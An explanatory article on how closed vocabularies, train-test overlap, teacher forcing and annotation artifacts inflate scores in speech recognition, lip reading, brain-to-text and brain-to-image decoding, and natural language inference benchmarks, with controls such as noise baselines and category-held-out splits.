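The recordings and the analysis of the sounds were identical in all four runs, so the drop from 69% to 5% came entirely from the language model. Word frequencies accounted for more than half of the drop, and knowing which words tend to follow which accounted for the rest. Two tuning settings also affect such results, and Chen later ran a larger set of experiments to account for them. But the pattern agrees with earlier work. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the best Resource Management recogniser got 3.6% of words wrong when a simple grammar limited which word could follow which, and 17% without the grammar.

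People depend far less than machines on a restrictive grammar to recognize words. In one experiment that Lippmann describes, listeners heard nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", with the main words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. They got 2% of those words wrong. The machines of the 1990s were much worse at recognizing individual words, and a restrictive grammar hid most of that weakness.

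### What perplexity leaves out

In the table above, conversation has a lower perplexity than newspaper text but twice the error rate. Much of the difference comes from how people talk in conversation, where they slur, hesitate and restart sentences. Lippmann describes an experiment by Mitch Weintraub in which volunteers had spontaneous telephone conversations and later read out transcripts of them. The recogniser got 52.6% of words wrong in the original conversations and 28.8% in the read versions. The words were the same, so neither vocabulary nor grammar can account for the gap.

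Noise and equipment also affect error rates. In a 1995 test of business news, the best recogniser, which had a 65,000-word vocabulary, had a WER of 6.6% with a microphone close to the speaker's mouth and about 24% with a cheap one that picked up sound from all directions. Panels of three human listeners stayed below 1% with both microphones. When researchers added loud car noise to *Wall Street Journal* sentences, a recogniser designed to cope with noise had a WER of 12.8%, compared with about 1% for people.

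Perplexity also treats all words as equally easy to tell apart, a limitation Jelinek himself conceded. Letters of the alphabet have a perplexity of 26 when all are equally likely, less than half that of Resource Management. Zue nevertheless reports similar error rates for the two, 4% for isolated letters and 4.5% for Resource Management's naval queries. "B", "D", "E", "P" and "T" differ only in a brief burst of sound at the start, while "cruiser" and "submarine" are hard to mix up.

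### Lip reading with 51 words

A similar problem arises when a computer reads lips from silent video. In 2016 Yannis Assael and colleagues at Oxford presented LipNet, a neural network that got 95.2% of words right on GRID, a collection of videos. Experienced human lip-readers did far worse on the same videos.

Every GRID sentence has six words in a fixed order: a command, a colour, a preposition, a letter, a digit and an adverb, as in "place blue at F 9 now". Each slot has four options, except the letter, which has 25, and the digit, which has 10. That makes 51 words and 64,000 possible sentences. If all the sentences are equally likely, the perplexity is the sixth root of 64,000, or 6.3, almost the same as the 1977 figure for Harpy's task. Four of the six words each have only four options, so a system could get two-thirds of the words right without identifying the letter or the digit.

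LipNet still had to use information from the video, since guessing would get only about 19% of the words right. It also did fairly well on people it hadn't seen in training, with a WER of 11.4%. In 2017 Joon Son Chung and colleagues tested one network design on both GRID and sentences from BBC television, where the speakers could say anything. Its WER was 3.0% on GRID and 50.2% on the television sentences. Even that was better than a professional lip-reader, who missed about three-quarters of the words in the television clips. Automated lip reading was improving quickly, and by 2023 the best systems had error rates below 20% on TED talks. But anyone judging by the GRID score in 2016 would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

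### Human parity on Switchboard

People also overestimate speech recognisers for reasons other than closed vocabularies. In Switchboard, a collection of recorded American telephone calls, pairs of speakers discussed an assigned topic, such as credit cards, using any words they liked. When Lippmann compared machines with people on these calls, the best recogniser got 43% of the words wrong and human transcribers got about 4% wrong.

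In October 2016 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity", with a WER of 5.9% on a standard set of Switchboard calls, the same as the professional transcribers in their comparison. IBM's system reached 5.5% in March 2017, but IBM's researchers measured human transcribers again and got 5.1%, so by that measure their system was still slightly less accurate than people. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% that August.

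This was major progress on an open-vocabulary test, but the test was narrow in other ways. The callers spoke American English, each was recorded on a separate channel, and most of the test callers also appeared in the training data. On a second set of calls, between friends and relatives, IBM's system got 10.3% of words wrong, compared with 6.8% for IBM's human transcribers. "Human parity" fairly described the Switchboard score, but it didn't mean that computers could transcribe any conversation as well as people could.

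Current tests cover a wider range of recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compares recognisers on recordings including audiobooks, talks, meetings and company earnings calls. The earnings calls come from companies around the world and, as *MDM-ASR* (2026) notes, include many accents. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, released in July 2025, gets 1.6% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings, 10.2% in meetings and 10.5% on earnings calls. Its vocabulary is open in all three, so the 10.2% figure is the relevant one for predicting how well it will transcribe a meeting.

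## Fixed sentence lists in brain-to-text decoding

GRID's rigid grammar still allows far too many sentences for a lip-reading system to memorise, but a list of 50 is easy to memorise. If the same 50 sentences appear in both training and testing, a decoder only has to identify which one the person is saying, and can then output the memorised words.

If a list contains 50 equally likely sentences of nine words each, the perplexity per word is the ninth root of 50, or about 1.5, far below that of random digits or even Harpy's task. The decoder that Makin, Moses and Chang described in 2020 identified sentences from a list of this kind.

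### How the decoder worked

The four participants were women with epilepsy who had electrode grids on the surface of the brain so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. They read sentences aloud from a screen. Two read from MOCHA-TIMIT, a set of 460 sentences that covers the ways English sounds run together. One read 30 descriptions of cartoon drawings, which contained about 125 different words, and one read from both sets.

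The researchers tested only sentences that a participant had read at least three times, so that they could train on two readings and test on one. No participant had time to read all 460 sentences that often, so the test covered only the first 50, which contain about 250 different words.

The system turned each reading into text in four steps:

1. It measured the strength of fast brain activity (70 to 150 cycles per second) at each electrode, about 200 times a second.
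2. A layer of filters condensed every 12 measurements into one.
3. An encoder network read the condensed sequence and summarised the whole sentence as a list of 800 numbers.
4. A decoder network started from that summary and wrote one word at a time, using the word it had just written to help choose the next, until it produced an end-of-sentence marker.

During training, the encoder also learned to predict the sound of the participant's voice, which helped it find the useful signals. Errors were several times higher without this step, which matters for patients who can no longer speak because they cannot provide the recordings.

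The best participant's word error rate (WER) averaged about 3% across 30 networks, each trained from scratch. One other participant got below 8%. A third, who had only two readings of each sentence for training, had a WER of about 53%. With at least 15 training readings, WER could fall below 25%, which the researchers treat as the limit of acceptable transcription. The best participant needed only four readings to reach that level. No participant supplied more than 40 minutes of training data.

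*Speech Decoding as Machine Translation* (2021), the team's later summary, presents the 3% as an improvement on a previous best of about 60%. Vocabulary size is a poor measure of difficulty when the test repeats whole sentences from training, so the earlier system's smaller vocabulary of about 100 words doesn't show that the new task was harder. The 3% also comes from the participant whose recordings the researchers used to tune the network's settings, and one of her ten test blocks was the block they had tuned on. They thought this unlikely to matter, and it probably changed the figure only slightly.

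### What the controls rule out

Sentences take different amounts of time to say, so a network might recognise them by length alone. To check this, Makin and colleagues retrained the networks on random noise of the same length as the brain recordings. The word error rate rose to about 100%, so sentence length and knowledge of the list were not enough without the brain activity. But the networks could still have been using that activity only to pick a sentence from the list.

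The researchers also compared their network with a system that could only pick sentences. It modelled each of the 50 sentences as a sequence of speech sounds and chose the one that best fitted the recording. Its WER was about 33%. Such a system gets nearly every word wrong when it picks the wrong sentence, so it probably misidentified about a third of the sentences. The new network clearly got more out of the recordings, but this doesn't show that it did something other than pick sentences, because the two systems differed in many other ways. Replacing the filter layer alone made the network's errors eight times as common. A fairer comparison would be a similar neural network trained only to name the sentence, which might also have reached 3%.

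The best evidence that the network learned words comes from extra training data. For the participant with a WER of 53%, Makin and colleagues added two readings of each of the other 410 MOCHA-TIMIT sentences, none of which was in the test. This lowered her WER by 31%. Extra sentences also helped the best participant when training included only two readings of the test sentences, but they didn't help a third participant. The researchers argue that a network that merely classified sentences would gain nothing from sentences outside the test, so theirs must have learned about words. This is plausible, but the extra recordings could also have taught the encoder which electrodes and patterns carry speech, which would help even a network that only classified sentences.

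The network seems to have relied heavily on the sentence list while also learning something about words. It decoded "she wore warm fleecy woolen overalls" as "the oasis was a mirage", and "he will allow a rare lie" as "where were you while we were away". Both outputs are complete sentences from the list that share almost no words with what the participant said. Other outputs combined pieces of sentences, such as "several adults the kids was eaten by", which a system that only picked whole sentences could not produce. Makin and colleagues suggest that the network's bias towards familiar sentences probably improved its overall accuracy.

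The researchers acknowledged that the decoder exploited the structure of its few sentences, and that nobody yet knew how much data a more general form of English would need. They concluded that decoding new sentences was possible, but they didn't report a test of it. They could have held back some of the other 410 sentences from training and tried to decode them. Even a poor score would have been better evidence about general speech than the 3% error rate.

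### Separating people but sharing the text

Sentence overlap is harder to spot when a study has many participants. *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that try to recover text from brain activity recorded outside the skull. In one collection of brain scans, volunteers listened to the same set of stories. If researchers put some volunteers in the training set and others in the test set, the system is tested on new people but with stories already used in training.

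Yin and colleagues trained a decoder called UniCoRN on this split and on one that separated both people and passages. They also shuffled the brain signals, and tested each trained decoder on extra passages that were definitely not in its training data. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the true text.

| How they split the data | Test set | Test set, shuffled signals | Extra unseen passages |
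|---|---|---|---|
| By person only | 49.6 | 47.4 | 18.4 |
| By person and passage | 22.8 | 18.2 | 21.6 |

When the training and test sets shared text, scrambling the brain signals lowered the decoder's score by only two points, while testing on new text lowered it by 31. The decoder had memorised the stories, which is easier under teacher forcing, where a decoder receives the correct previous words. When the sets shared no text, the decoder scored 4.6 points higher with real signals than with shuffled ones, so the brain data may have contributed a little. On a stricter version of the score that also counts matching two- and three-word sequences, the decoder got 1.4 out of 100.

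### Pictures from brain scans

Systems that reconstruct what a person is looking at have a similar problem, even though no picture appears in both the training and test sets. Around 2023, researchers began to combine brain scans with image generators and produced very realistic images. In these systems, a translator, often a simple linear regression, converts brain activity into a list of numbers that describes the picture's content, and a generator turns that description into an image.

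In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two systems that reconstruct images from brain activity, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both had used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which has 30,000 brain samples per person. The researchers mapped the descriptions of NSD's photographs and found only about 40 clusters, most of which could be summed up in one word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test sets shared the same clusters, and many test photographs closely resembled training photographs, even in layout.

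When tested on another dataset, Deeprecon, whose designers had kept the training and test categories apart, the systems still produced realistic images, but these resembled the originals much less. Even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic scenes. An older, simpler method, iCNN, did reasonably well on both datasets.

To find out why, they removed one cluster at a time from the NSD training data and checked whether the translator could place test pictures from that cluster. With skiing pictures removed, for example, it would have to recognise skiing without having trained on it. Its accuracy was often 0%. Accuracy was much higher when they removed the same number of pictures without emptying a cluster, so the smaller training set didn't cause the failures.

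In a harder test, the translator's output had to match the right test picture better than any of 8,859 training pictures, and it almost never did. Even a small error could cause a failure because so many of the pictures were similar, but the features that iCNN used did moderately well on the same test.

Shirakawa and colleagues also shuffled the brain data to remove any information about the pictures. They still got convincing images when they chose the best of five attempts by similarity to the original, as StableDiffusionReconstruction had done for its published examples. Brain-Diffuser's developers hadn't selected images this way, and a later report on StableDiffusionReconstruction chose them at random. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic images came largely from classifying brain activity into familiar categories and letting the generator fill in the rest.

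### Output dimension collapse

Part of the explanation is mathematical. When a linear regression uses the same brain signals to predict every feature of a picture, its prediction is always a weighted sum of the training pictures' features:

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here yᵢ is the list of features for training picture i, and the brain activity determines only the weights m. Suppose three features record how much a picture shows animals, vehicles and food, and every training picture scores zero for food. Any weighted sum of these lists also scores zero for food, so the system can't predict food even when the person is looking at it.

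Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, a translator trained on a few clusters never identified a new one. When trained on enough clusters, it identified new ones as well as old ones, even with the same total amount of training data. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, so training data would not need to include every possible kind of picture.

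A small training set can cause the same collapse without any clusters. In *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) used 1,200 training pictures and about a million features. They calculated the smallest error that any weighted sum of the training features could achieve. This minimum was 70% as large as the translator's actual error on natural photographs and 40% as large on artificial shapes. A regression that selects different brain signals for each feature can avoid the collapse in principle, but it reduced errors only modestly on real scans.

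### Scores that hide the failure

Researchers often score reconstructions by two-way identification, which asks whether the output is more similar to the true picture than to another test picture. Shirakawa and colleagues give a formula for a system that can tell k equally common categories apart but can't distinguish pictures within a category. If q is its accuracy when the two pictures come from different categories, its expected score is:

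accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

With two categories and q = 1, the score is 75%. With 40 categories, it is nearly 99%, even though the system decodes nothing about a picture except its category. The score can stay high even when the category is wrong. If the system decodes a skiing photograph as surfing, the result may still look more like skiing than like a pizza.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), an independent team, have since measured this gap in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*. They removed every picture containing a broad category, such as animals, from one person's training data, then tested the decoder on pictures from that category. They used object-detection software to check whether the right object, such as a zebra, appeared in the reconstruction. The table gives averages over four people and 12 categories.

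| Decoder | Right object, category in training | Right object, category removed | Two-way score, category in training | Two-way score, category removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 93.0% | 83.5% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 95.0% | 91.9% |

MindEye2 lost nearly four-fifths of its ability to show the right object, while its two-way score fell by less than ten points. It had also trained on scans of other people viewing the missing category, animals, but these didn't help enough. But Brain-IT kept almost two-thirds of its ability, so "classification plus invention" describes some decoders better than others.

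As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict brain activity from pictures and used it to create artificial scans for photographs of the missing category. After also training on these scans, MindEye2 showed the right object in 28.8% of cases. This broadens the training data without more time in the scanner, but it also means the category is no longer new to the decoder.

### Better ways to split the data

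A device limited to set phrases can fairly be tested on new readings of sentences from its training data, but a claim about decoding speech needs test sentences that were absent from training, as in the implant study by Willett and colleagues. When several people hear the same stories, researchers have to keep both the people and the passages used for testing out of the training data, which means discarding some data. Yin and colleagues suggest testing new volunteers on new material.

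For pictures, the equivalent is to split by category. Kim and colleagues removed every photograph whose labels mentioned the category, because removing a cluster can miss photographs such as a street scene with a dog in the corner. Even then, the image generator may have been trained on the test photographs, since NSD's pictures come from a public collection that developers probably used. Shirakawa and colleagues therefore recommend test images that aren't on the internet.

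Practice is still mixed. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026) uses 1,654 image classes for training and 200 others for testing on one dataset, but keeps the standard split on NSD. *AVID* (2026), a dataset for decoding mental images evoked by spoken descriptions, places each item in either the training set or the test set, but warns that related descriptions may appear in both. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose ten reporting items for studies of mental imagery and a check on how much the output depends on the brain signal. None of the ten studies they examined reported every item in a form readers could fully check.

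Researchers can also train a system on parts and test it on new combinations. Shirakawa and colleagues describe an early experiment in which researchers trained a decoder on scans of brain responses to 400 random black-and-white patterns, each on a 10-by-10 grid. By predicting the contrast at each location separately and combining the results, the decoder could reconstruct crosses and letters it had never trained on. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* applies the idea to speech. A participant read individual Chinese characters aloud to train the decoder, then read whole sentences for the test, so the decoder had no sentence recordings to memorise.

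## When a language model supplies the text

A decoder can't memorise test sentences that are kept out of its training data, but it can still guess. Most systems that turn brain activity into sentences now include a language model, which can write fluent sentences from a very weak brain signal, or from none.

At each position in a sentence, such a decoder combines two kinds of evidence:

P(word | signal, earlier words) ∝ P(signal | word) × P(word | earlier words)

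The first factor on the right measures how well a word fits the brain recording, and the second comes from the language model. Suppose a patient wants to say "I'd like a glass of wine". After "glass of", the language model gives "water" a probability of 60% and "wine" 30%. If the recording fits "wine" 1.5 times as well as "water", the decoder still writes "water", because 0.6 is more than 1.5 × 0.3. If the recording is pure noise, it fits every word equally well, and the decoder writes whatever the language model rates most likely.

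Combining a language model with the recorded signal is sensible. Speech recognisers have done it for decades, and implanted speech decoders do too, but both have much stronger signals than non-invasive brain recordings. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Decoding worked best when the language model had more weight for imagined speech, where the signal is weaker, than for speech people listened to.

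### Open-vocabulary claims for EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. In 2022 Zhenhailong Wang and Heng Ji published a system for "open-vocabulary" EEG-to-text decoding. They used ZuCo, a public collection of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. Eye tracking showed which word each person was looking at, making it possible to extract 840 measurements of brain activity per word. An encoder network converted these into input for BART, a language model already trained on ordinary text, which then wrote the sentence. The following year, Yiqun Duan and colleagues presented DeWave, which could also decode raw EEG without markers for where each word began.

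BART can write any English word, so the vocabulary was open. In later re-tests, both systems scored about 40 on BLEU-1, the word-overlap score that Yin and colleagues used, which also penalises outputs that are too short. These scores depended on teacher forcing, so they don't show that the systems could pick up two words in five from a person's scalp.

A language model usually learns by predicting each word of a text from the correct words before it. This method, called teacher forcing, speeds up training because an early mistake doesn't affect the predictions that follow. If researchers also use it during testing, the system receives the correct earlier words even when it predicted them wrongly. A patient's device couldn't work this way, because it wouldn't have the correct words.

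### One sentence, word by word

*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes a table showing sample outputs from Wang and Ji's model under teacher forcing beside the true sentences. One test sentence was "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one" (the misspelling is in the data).

| Correct words so far | True next word | Model's output |
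|---|---|---|
| It's | not | a |
| It's not | a | a |
| … not a | particularly | bad |
| … a particularly | good | good |
| … particularly good | film | movie |
| … good film, | but | but |
| … film, but | neither | it |
| … but neither | is | is |
| … neither is | it | it |
| … is it | a | bad |
| … it a | monsterous | bad |
| … a monsterous | one | one |

Half of these outputs are right, and anyone who knew English and the earlier words could have guessed most of them without an EEG. After "but neither", the next word is very likely to be "is". The model's mistakes also don't affect later words. It wrote "movie" instead of "film", but then received "film" and continued from there. When Jo and colleagues trained and tested the model on random numbers instead of EEG, it produced exactly the same output for this sentence.

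Without teacher forcing, the model continues from its own words. It began with "He", a common way to start a Wikipedia sentence, then wrote "was" and "elected". Each word made the next one more likely, and the result was "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." With random numbers as input, the model wrote about a man who had studied at the University of Virginia. Both sentences are fluent but unrelated to the film review.

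### Replacing the brain with noise

Jo and colleagues trained one version of the model on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each version on both. No test sentence appeared in the training data, so memorised sentences can't explain the scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing | BLEU-1 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
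| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

The model did as well on noise as on brain activity, with or without teacher forcing. The last row is an input-removed baseline, the score a system can reach when researchers withhold the real input. Makin and colleagues ran a similar control on their sentence decoder, and the same idea underlies choices-only accuracy on multiple-choice exams. Training on noise makes the baseline stricter because the model can then learn everything that can be learned from the text alone. A model trained on EEG might fail on noise only because noise is unfamiliar.

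In Jo and colleagues' results with real EEG, teacher forcing raised BLEU-1 scores 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold, depending on the language model and the reading material, although they report an increase of at least threefold. The increase is larger for versions of BLEU that also count longer sequences of words. Without teacher forcing, the model in the table had a word error rate of 108%.

*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ZuCo with eight models. These included BrainBART (the paper's name for Wang and Ji's system) and DeWave, whose developers had said they used teacher forcing to stop errors from accumulating. The noise scores come from models both trained and tested on noise.

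| Model | With teacher forcing: EEG | With teacher forcing: noise | Without: EEG | Without: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBART | 39.12 | 39.50 | 13.75 | 14.18 |
| BELT | 42.04 | 42.16 | 15.55 | 15.52 |
| DeWave | 41.25 | 41.62 | 14.36 | 14.42 |
| Pegasus | 38.09 | 39.12 | 8.39 | 9.14 |
| T5 | 43.33 | 43.60 | 16.59 | 15.50 |
| EEGPT | 43.00 | 43.34 | 16.34 | 16.04 |
| EEGNet | – | – | 7.30 | 7.54 |
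| EEG-Conformer | – | – | 12.54 | 11.30 |

(The paper's own table has the labels for the two conditions the wrong way round, as a comparison with Jo and colleagues' scores makes clear.)

With teacher forcing, noise scored slightly higher than EEG for all six models that have such scores. Without it, EEG scored higher for four models and noise for the other four. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise. These models made no measurable use of word information in the EEG on these data, though this doesn't prove that EEG contains none.

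### Repeating the sentences

Zhang and colleagues blame the data. One person's EEG changes over hours and days as attention drifts and electrodes shift, and ZuCo has no recordings of the same person reading the same sentence on several occasions. So over eight days they recorded two volunteers silently recalling Chinese sentences they had just read. In the last four days, each volunteer recalled every sentence 16 times.

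The researchers also had each model predict a list of numbers representing the sentence's meaning instead of writing text. The score was the correlation between this list and the one a language model produced from the true sentence. All eight models scored higher with EEG than with noise. BrainBART scored 14.9% with EEG and 6.0% with noise, and the best model, EEGPT, scored 17.1% and 6.5%. When they replaced the repetitions with new sentences, BrainBART's score with EEG fell to 6.0%, no better than with noise.

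Repetition hardly helped the models write text. BrainBART's BLEU-1 score was 14.4 with EEG input and 14.2 with noise. That comparison is questionable, because the paper reports identical noise scores, to two decimal places, for the Chinese recordings and for ZuCo, which is in English.

The signal in the volunteers' recordings also appears to be weak. On one measure of similarity, two recordings from the same person close together in time scored 21.7% when the sentence was the same and 21.5% when it was different. On different days, the scores were 18.3% and 17.7%. The timing of the recordings therefore affected similarity much more than the sentence being recalled. On another measure, recordings of the same sentence were also slightly more alike. Zhang and colleagues estimate that EEG would need about 700 repetitions per sentence to match the quality of machine translation, assuming no diminishing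 returns.

Repeating sentences also reintroduces a closed set. The schedule implies only 252 different sentences over the last four days. In one experiment, the researchers trained EEGPT on earlier repetitions and tested it on the last two repetitions of every sentence. Adding sentences to the training data improved decoding until the data covered all the test sentences, and adding more made no difference after that. In Makin and colleagues' study, by contrast, training on sentences from outside the test had improved decoding for some participants. The EEG result is therefore evidence that a model can tell familiar sentences apart slightly better than chance, which is far from open-vocabulary decoding. Repetition is still a reasonable way to cope with a noisy signal, but researchers could keep some of the repeated sentences out of training altogether.

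### What a noise control can miss

A system can pass a noise control and still depend on a closed set of sentences. *NeuSpeech* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) decoded MEG recordings of people listening to stories, without teacher forcing. BLEU-1 was about 58 with MEG and zero with noise. But the roughly 29,000 recordings covered only 661 different sentences, about 44 recordings each, and the researchers split the data by recording, not by sentence, so nearly every test sentence must also have been in the training data. The paper reports that results on held-out material were "relatively low".

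A noise control can also be too easy to pass if the noise removes more than the brain activity. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced MEG recordings of varying length with noise of the same lengths. The system still ranked the correct next piece of text first 66.3% of the time, because the length of a recording carried information about the sentence. Fixed-length noise would have hidden this problem.

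In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) found a subtler leak in the 2025 decoder that picked the right word out of 50 in 20% of cases. That decoder took a three-second window of brain activity from the start of each word and processed all the windows in a sentence together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlapped. A network could match the shared part to work out how long each word had lasted, which gives a clue to the word because "the", for example, is usually much shorter than "tomorrow".

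They retrained the decoder on a newer MEG dataset, where it scored 22.3% on 50 words. It scored 22.0% with artificial signals that contained no brain activity but overlapped in the same way. When the network processed each window of real MEG separately, accuracy fell to 9.5%. That is still nearly five times chance, so the recordings contain information about words, but much less than the original figure of ten times chance suggested. The original study's results also fit this explanation. Processing whole sentences together failed to help in only two of its nine datasets, and those were the two in which every word had the same amount of time.

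### Heard speech with 92 words

After removing the leak, Jayalath and Parker Jones combined their word decoder with a language model, Qwen3-8B. They tested it on 100 short requests that a patient might make, using a 92-word vocabulary. They assembled each sentence from separate recordings of its words, which one volunteer had heard in audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences. With one recording per word, the WER was 65.6%. With five recordings per word, they ran a full set of controls:

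| What the system used | WER |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Language model and brain recordings | 36.6% |
| Language model and brain data from the wrong words | 88.3% |
| Language model and noise | 97.1% |

Adding the brain recordings to the language model halved its error rate, so the recordings did contribute. The table also shows why noise alone isn't a sufficient control. Noise made the system do worse than the language model on its own (a WER of 97.1% versus 73.8%), so the language model alone is the fairest baseline. Against that baseline, a single recording per word reduced the WER by only eight points.

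The language model got about a quarter of the words right without any brain data because the test gave it so much information. It had the list of 92 possible words, the number of words in each sentence, and instructions describing a patient making a short request to hospital staff. When a generic instruction replaced that description, the full system's word error rate rose from 36.6% to 55.2%. The decoder was also given the time at which each word began.

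Results for unrestricted speech are much worse. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) gives 88% as the best reported word error rate for full sentences that people heard. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones) presented the first such result to clearly beat chance, but Jayalath and Parker Jones now list that system among those that built on the method with the timing leak. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) describes open-vocabulary speech decoding without implants as still out of reach, and the contest uses a 50-word vocabulary.

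### Typing while wearing a scanner

The strongest non-invasive results come from people typing. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 volunteers to memorise short Spanish sentences and type them while an MEG or EEG machine recorded their brain activity. Meta's Brain2Qwerty system chose among 29 characters for each keystroke, and a language model then corrected the text. On average, Brain2Qwerty got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG.

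Brain2Qwerty passes the control that the word decoder failed. Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced its MEG input with artificial signals that preserved the timing of the keystrokes. Accuracy, averaged with each character weighted equally, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the chance level of 3.45%. The system's wrong guesses also tended to be keys near the correct one, which suggests that it was detecting finger movements.

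The language model still made a visible difference. One volunteer typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the system returned the intended sentence, "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). The 29 characters can spell any Spanish word, but the sentences contained only a few hundred different words. For words absent from the training data, the system got 68% of characters wrong before the language model corrected the text.

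A second version used much more data, 22,000 English sentences from nine people who each typed for ten hours. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports an average WER of 39%, and about 22% for the best participant. *Text Without Typing* (2026) gives the first version's WER as 43% and says the new one uses a language model, Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to correct each decoded sentence. The new version doesn't need to know when each keystroke happened, which removes the most obvious source of a timing leak. But neither the paper's abstract nor Meta's announcement gives a score for noise input or for the language model alone, so it's unclear how much of the 61% word accuracy comes from the brain recordings.

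Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) contrasts that 61% with 8% for other non-invasive methods. But typing is a different task from decoding speech, and the volunteers were moving their fingers. Mantegna and colleagues see no clear way for patients who can't move their fingers to use a decoder based on typing.

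## Small label sets and multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice exam gives even more help than the 92-word list in Jayalath and Parker Jones's experiment, since each question comes with only a few answers, one of which is right.

Suppose an exam question gives the equation x³ + 2x = 33, where x is a whole number, and offers the options 2, 3, 4 and 5. A student who can't solve the equation can still eliminate options. Because 33 is odd, x can't be 2 or 4, and 5³ is more than 33. The student could also put each option into the equation until one fits. A student who makes a mistake and gets 3.2 will see that it isn't an option and will probably pick 3. Even someone who can't read the equation might find a clue in the options, for example if the exam's author tends to put the right answer between two wrong ones.

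Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formally distinguish producing an answer from choosing one. To produce an answer, a model sees only the question and has to output one of the correct responses. To choose an answer, it only has to tell one correct response apart from a few wrong ones, and it can use any feature that separates them, even one unrelated to the question. Teachers have long known about this problem. Frederick Kelly, who introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 because they were quick to grade, later warned that they reduced learning to finding shortcuts.

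### Guessing the label from half the item

In language research, some of the clearest early evidence came from natural language inference, a task with three labels. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). The best-known datasets are SNLI, from 2015, and MultiNLI (or MNLI), from 2018. Researchers created them by giving crowdworkers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each label.

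In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypotheses, without the premises. It still chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Nobody can know whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier must have been using clues in the hypotheses' wording.

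The clues came from the crowdworkers' habits. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which replaces the details with something vaguer. The worker added a motive for the neutral hypothesis (she is selling the sticks to provide for her family) and a "not" for the contradiction. Across the dataset, words like "animal" and "outdoors" suggested entailment, while "nobody" and "sleeping" suggested contradiction. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

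Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" items, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it hadn't. The best of three leading systems, all of which were given the premise, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. A system that used only the classifier's clues would have got almost every hard item wrong, so the best system was probably using the premise too. But its overall SNLI score of 86.5% made it look better at inference than it was.

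Other datasets had the same weakness. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found models shown only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. Deleting the easy items can create new clues. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", then "no" becomes a sign that the label isn't contradiction.

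### Tests built to defeat a shortcut

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect a shortcut that needs both sentences. One such shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for the same hypothesis if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

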